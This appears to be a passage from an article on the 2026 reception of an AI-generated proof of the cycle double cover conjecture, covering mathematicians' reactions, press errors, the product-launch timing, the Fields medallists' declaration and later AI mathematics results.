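Noga Alon, who had proved a bound on cycle covers with Michael Tarsi, told Scientific American in comments published on 14 July that the conjecture was well known and the proof was surprisingly short. He also called the result "yet another impressive example" of AI tools that are already changing mathematical research. "Yet another" probably refers to results like the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May, on which Alon had co-written a commentary.

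According to The Decoder, Thomas Bloom called it "a very nice proof" but complained about the missing citations and expected models to solve only a small proportion of open problems this way. The Decoder concludes that he leans towards seeing the model as recombining existing knowledge rather than creating something new. The two are hard to separate here, since the proof combines an old plan with equations that Hušek and Šámal consider new.

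In July, two other graph theorists, Geelen and Carmesin, signaled that they accepted the proof by putting the word "theorem" in their titles. Mathematicians call a statement a conjecture until they accept a proof of it. Carmesin's post for other specialists begins by assuming that they have "probably all heard" about the announcement. He describes the proof as "fully automated" but gives no opinion on what that means for mathematics.

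Some of the people most closely associated with the problem don't appear to have commented in public. They include Paul Seymour, who stated the conjecture in 1979, as well as Luis Goddyn, Matt DeVos and Bojan Mohar.

### How the story spread

Scientific American interviewed mathematicians for its article, and at least two foreign outlets seem to have relied on it for reports published six days later, on 20 July. In the Bahraini daily Al-Bilad, *"شات جي بي تي" يثبت فرضية رياضية استعصت على العلماء* (2026) opens with the same three points as Scientific American, in the same order: the problem had gone unsolved for more than half a century, OpenAI only had to tell the model not to give up, and the proof came out together with the model. On the Russian regional site Yuzhny Federalny, *ChatGPT за час нашла доказательства 50-летней математической гипотезы* (2026) repeats Alon's view of AI and the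 magazine's comparison of the prompt to a schoolteacher's mix of praise and instructions.

The Decoder, a German technology site, focused its report on Bloom's comments and described the prompt in some detail. In Australia, Adam Spencer wrote an enthusiastic explanation for a general audience, using buses to illustrate the problem.

The Chinese technology site DoNews published *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra 小时内证明循环双覆盖猜想* (2026) on 12 July, earlier than most outlets. The article is a single paragraph that ends with a notice that an AI model generated the text automatically. It mentions the reduction to cubic graphs and the eight-flow theorem, which is more mathematical detail than most newspapers gave, but it also contains the most mistakes.

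### Errors in the coverage

| Outlet | What it reported | What is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific American | Eight loops are always enough | Eight even subgraphs are enough, and each may consist of many cycles |
| The Decoder | The conjecture is about any network | It is about networks without a bridge |
| DoNews | The proof uses linear algebra over GF(3), the number system with three elements | The number system has two elements, 0 and 1 |
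| DoNews | The model worked entirely offline | The prompt allowed web searches for background and standard theorems |
| DoNews | There are no citations | The paper has ten references |
| DoNews | Nobody had formally verified the proof | OpenAI's Lean repository is dated 9 July |
| Yuzhny Federalny | "Mathematicians" at Princeton think AI is changing research | Alon was the only one quoted |
| Yuzhny Federalny | Scientists compared the prompt to a schoolteacher's method | The journalist made the comparison |

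Eight cycles are not always enough. In a graph made of five triangles that all share one vertex, the triangles are the only cycles, so a double cover must contain each of them twice, for a total of ten. But two even subgraphs are enough for this graph, because each can consist of all five triangles. There is no limit to how many cycles larger graphs can need.

The mistake is easy to make because graph theorists use the word "cycle" in both senses. Ulyanov, who described OpenAI's construction correctly in the same month, warned readers that in one section a "cycle" means an even subgraph, which need not be connected.

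The mistake about GF(3) would break the proof, because the last step needs an even total to be zero. In the K4 example the total was ten, which is 0 modulo 2 but 1 modulo 3. The error may come from OpenAI's typesetting. The paper's symbol for three-bit strings is an F with a raised 3 and a lowered 2. In text copied from the PDF, the 3 directly follows the F and the 2 falls on the next line, so a summarizing program could easily misread the symbol as "F₃", another name for GF(3).

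Like DoNews, The Decoder simplifies the rules on web searches. It correctly reports that OpenAI told the model not to look up whether the conjecture had been solved, but omits that the model was allowed to search for background. A reader of either report could conclude that the model had no access to the literature.

### A proof released with a product

Scientific American wrote that OpenAI "timed the proof" to the public release of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Bahraini version says more neutrally that the two events coincided. OpenAI did not hide the connection, since Ethan Knight announced the model's availability and the proof in the same post. But neither the paper nor the prompt gives the date of the run, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI held a finished proof for the launch or found it just before.

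Michael Harris, a Columbia University mathematician who co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, had criticized this use of mathematics five weeks earlier. In The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), an AFP news agency report, he described "a competition to the death" in which the main AI companies use mathematics to attract investment. Anthropic had just moved closer to a stock market listing, and observers expected OpenAI to follow soon. Announcing a proof of a famous conjecture together with a new product fits Harris's description well.

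OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered this criticism. In its favour, outsiders could try the model themselves. According to Quanta Magazine, the unit-distance result in May had come from an internal model that the public couldn't use. Other people soon got their own results with GPT-5.6. For example, the AI researcher Dmitry Rybin used GPT-5.6 Pro to find a counterexample to the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, an almost 30-year-old problem about sending goods through a network along several routes.

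According to PCWPlus' *A ChatGPT megcáfolhatott egy közel 30 éves matematikai sejtést*, a Hungarian report of 26 July, Rybin wrote four prompts totalling 58 words. The first asked for a counterexample, and the other three told the model to keep looking. The search took about five and a half hours. So people outside OpenAI could also get results like the one in the launch demonstration, even if OpenAI's staff chose the example that would attract the most attention.

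OpenAI's commercial motive is another reason to expect that it reported only its successes, though the motive does not affect whether the proof is correct.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

Two months later, on 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration protesting the use of famous problems as demonstrations. Terence Tao, who signed it, posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). The signatories wrote that the companies' push to solve problems "as a benchmark is detrimental to the science of mathematics".

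The signatories argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that somebody had found new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution until students could read it in a textbook. The signatories fear that AI companies pursue only the solution, which is a proxy for understanding, and that the "mass production" of answers could destroy the conditions that produce new ideas. They also object to hurried announcements that leave no time for a proper write-up or for crediting earlier work. They don't reject AI, which they think could speed up "genuine mathematical study and understanding".

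The declaration doesn't mention the cycle double cover conjecture. The signatories drafted it within about a week, during which OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, calls that week perhaps the most consequential in the history of mathematics. Howlett also reports that Tao's position had changed. A few months earlier he had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video, which he now called "that infamous advertisement".

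The main complaint, that answers arrive without understanding, applies only weakly to the July proof. Its argument is short enough for one person to understand completely, and the process the signatories describe took weeks instead of years. By early August, Oum had given a talk on the proof and written an exposition for undergraduates. But this work was done by mathematicians outside the company, and the signatories say mathematicians must do it for AI's ideas to become "fully alive".

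The complaint about haste fits better, given the dispute over citations, although OpenAI has since had nearly five months to add the missing reference.

Oum supported the declaration, calling it very timely in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24. He said that some AI companies care only about solving an open problem and neglect the work of understanding the solution and developing it further. Oum did that work for OpenAI's proof. Mathematicians traditionally take their time over a finished paper and then give talks, so that everyone can make progress together, but Oum found this largely missing from the recent AI announcements. He also worried that attacking problems in bulk and reporting the few successes could turn mathematics into a wasteland by cutting off its young shoots.

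Willison (2026) quotes Tao as saying that companies and others are now mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion", which could make such problems scarce. Doctoral students can no longer work on the cycle double cover conjecture as an open problem, though harder questions remain, such as whether five even subgraphs are enough.

More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration by 18 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician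 can fully absorb. Interpreting what an AI system produces may likewise take a "village" of mathematicians, and Nguyen doesn't think this is necessarily bad.

A small group of people was enough to do this work for the July proof. Nguyen and the signatories agree that people have to do it, but they disagree about whether the division of labour is healthy when companies get the publicity and set the pace.

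Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, declined to sign the letter. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) appeared on both his blog and Tao's. Gowers begins with his attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about age 11. He failed, but he discovered a general rule about sequences of powers while looking at the differences between successive cubes, and he writes that he learned a lot from the attempt.

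### Larger results

Before the proof, Simon Fraser University's *The Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* called the conjecture one of the most famous problems in graph theory. In July, Spencer thought the proof "might (!?!?) be a true landmark in the history of mathematics". However, it was never widely regarded as the first great AI proof. Quanta Magazine calls the unit-distance result "the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model", and Scientific American had called that result the first AI proof that a top journal would probably have accepted from human authors.

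The next major result came nine days after the cycle double cover announcement, on 19 July, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that an AI model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dated from 1939. The conjecture was that the output of a polynomial map always determines the input if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. In the counterexample, the determinant is −2 everywhere, but three different inputs give the same output.

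Alpöge's post drew more than 20 million views in two days, according to Roytburg's (2026) Fortune article, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*. The article's short history of AI successes in mathematics goes from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to the unit-distance problem and then to the Jacobian conjecture. It leaves out the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which OpenAI had announced less than two weeks before.

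The July proof explains its result better than the Jacobian counterexample does, as some reactions to the counterexample show. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who had suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, told Fortune that one can check that the counterexample is correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". The cycle double cover proof can be told as a story, and its last step is the fact that every edge has two ends. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said in the same article that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain", which is easy with a two-page argument from linear algebra.

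In September the Navier–Stokes solution overshadowed both. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to find it, as Awan (2026) reports in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, compared with one hour for the cycle double cover conjecture. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called it "a milestone in the history of mathematics", close to the wording Spencer had suggested for the July proof. The society also noted that OpenAI's paper presents the solution as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models. By contrast, OpenAI credits the whole argument of the July proof to the model.

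By then even mathematicians who followed the subject closely were struggling to keep up. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026), Matt Baker wrote that something massive happened every time he was ready to write about AI, with a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem one week and Navier–Stokes the next. At the end of November, American public radio covered another AI solution in *Did AI just solve a century-old math problem?* (Brumfiel, 2026).

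Specialists, who compare the proof with other work in graph theory, still thought highly of it. In September, two months after the announcement and in the same month as the Navier–Stokes solution, Zhang described the conjecture as having long been one of the "central and most challenging open problems in graph theory".
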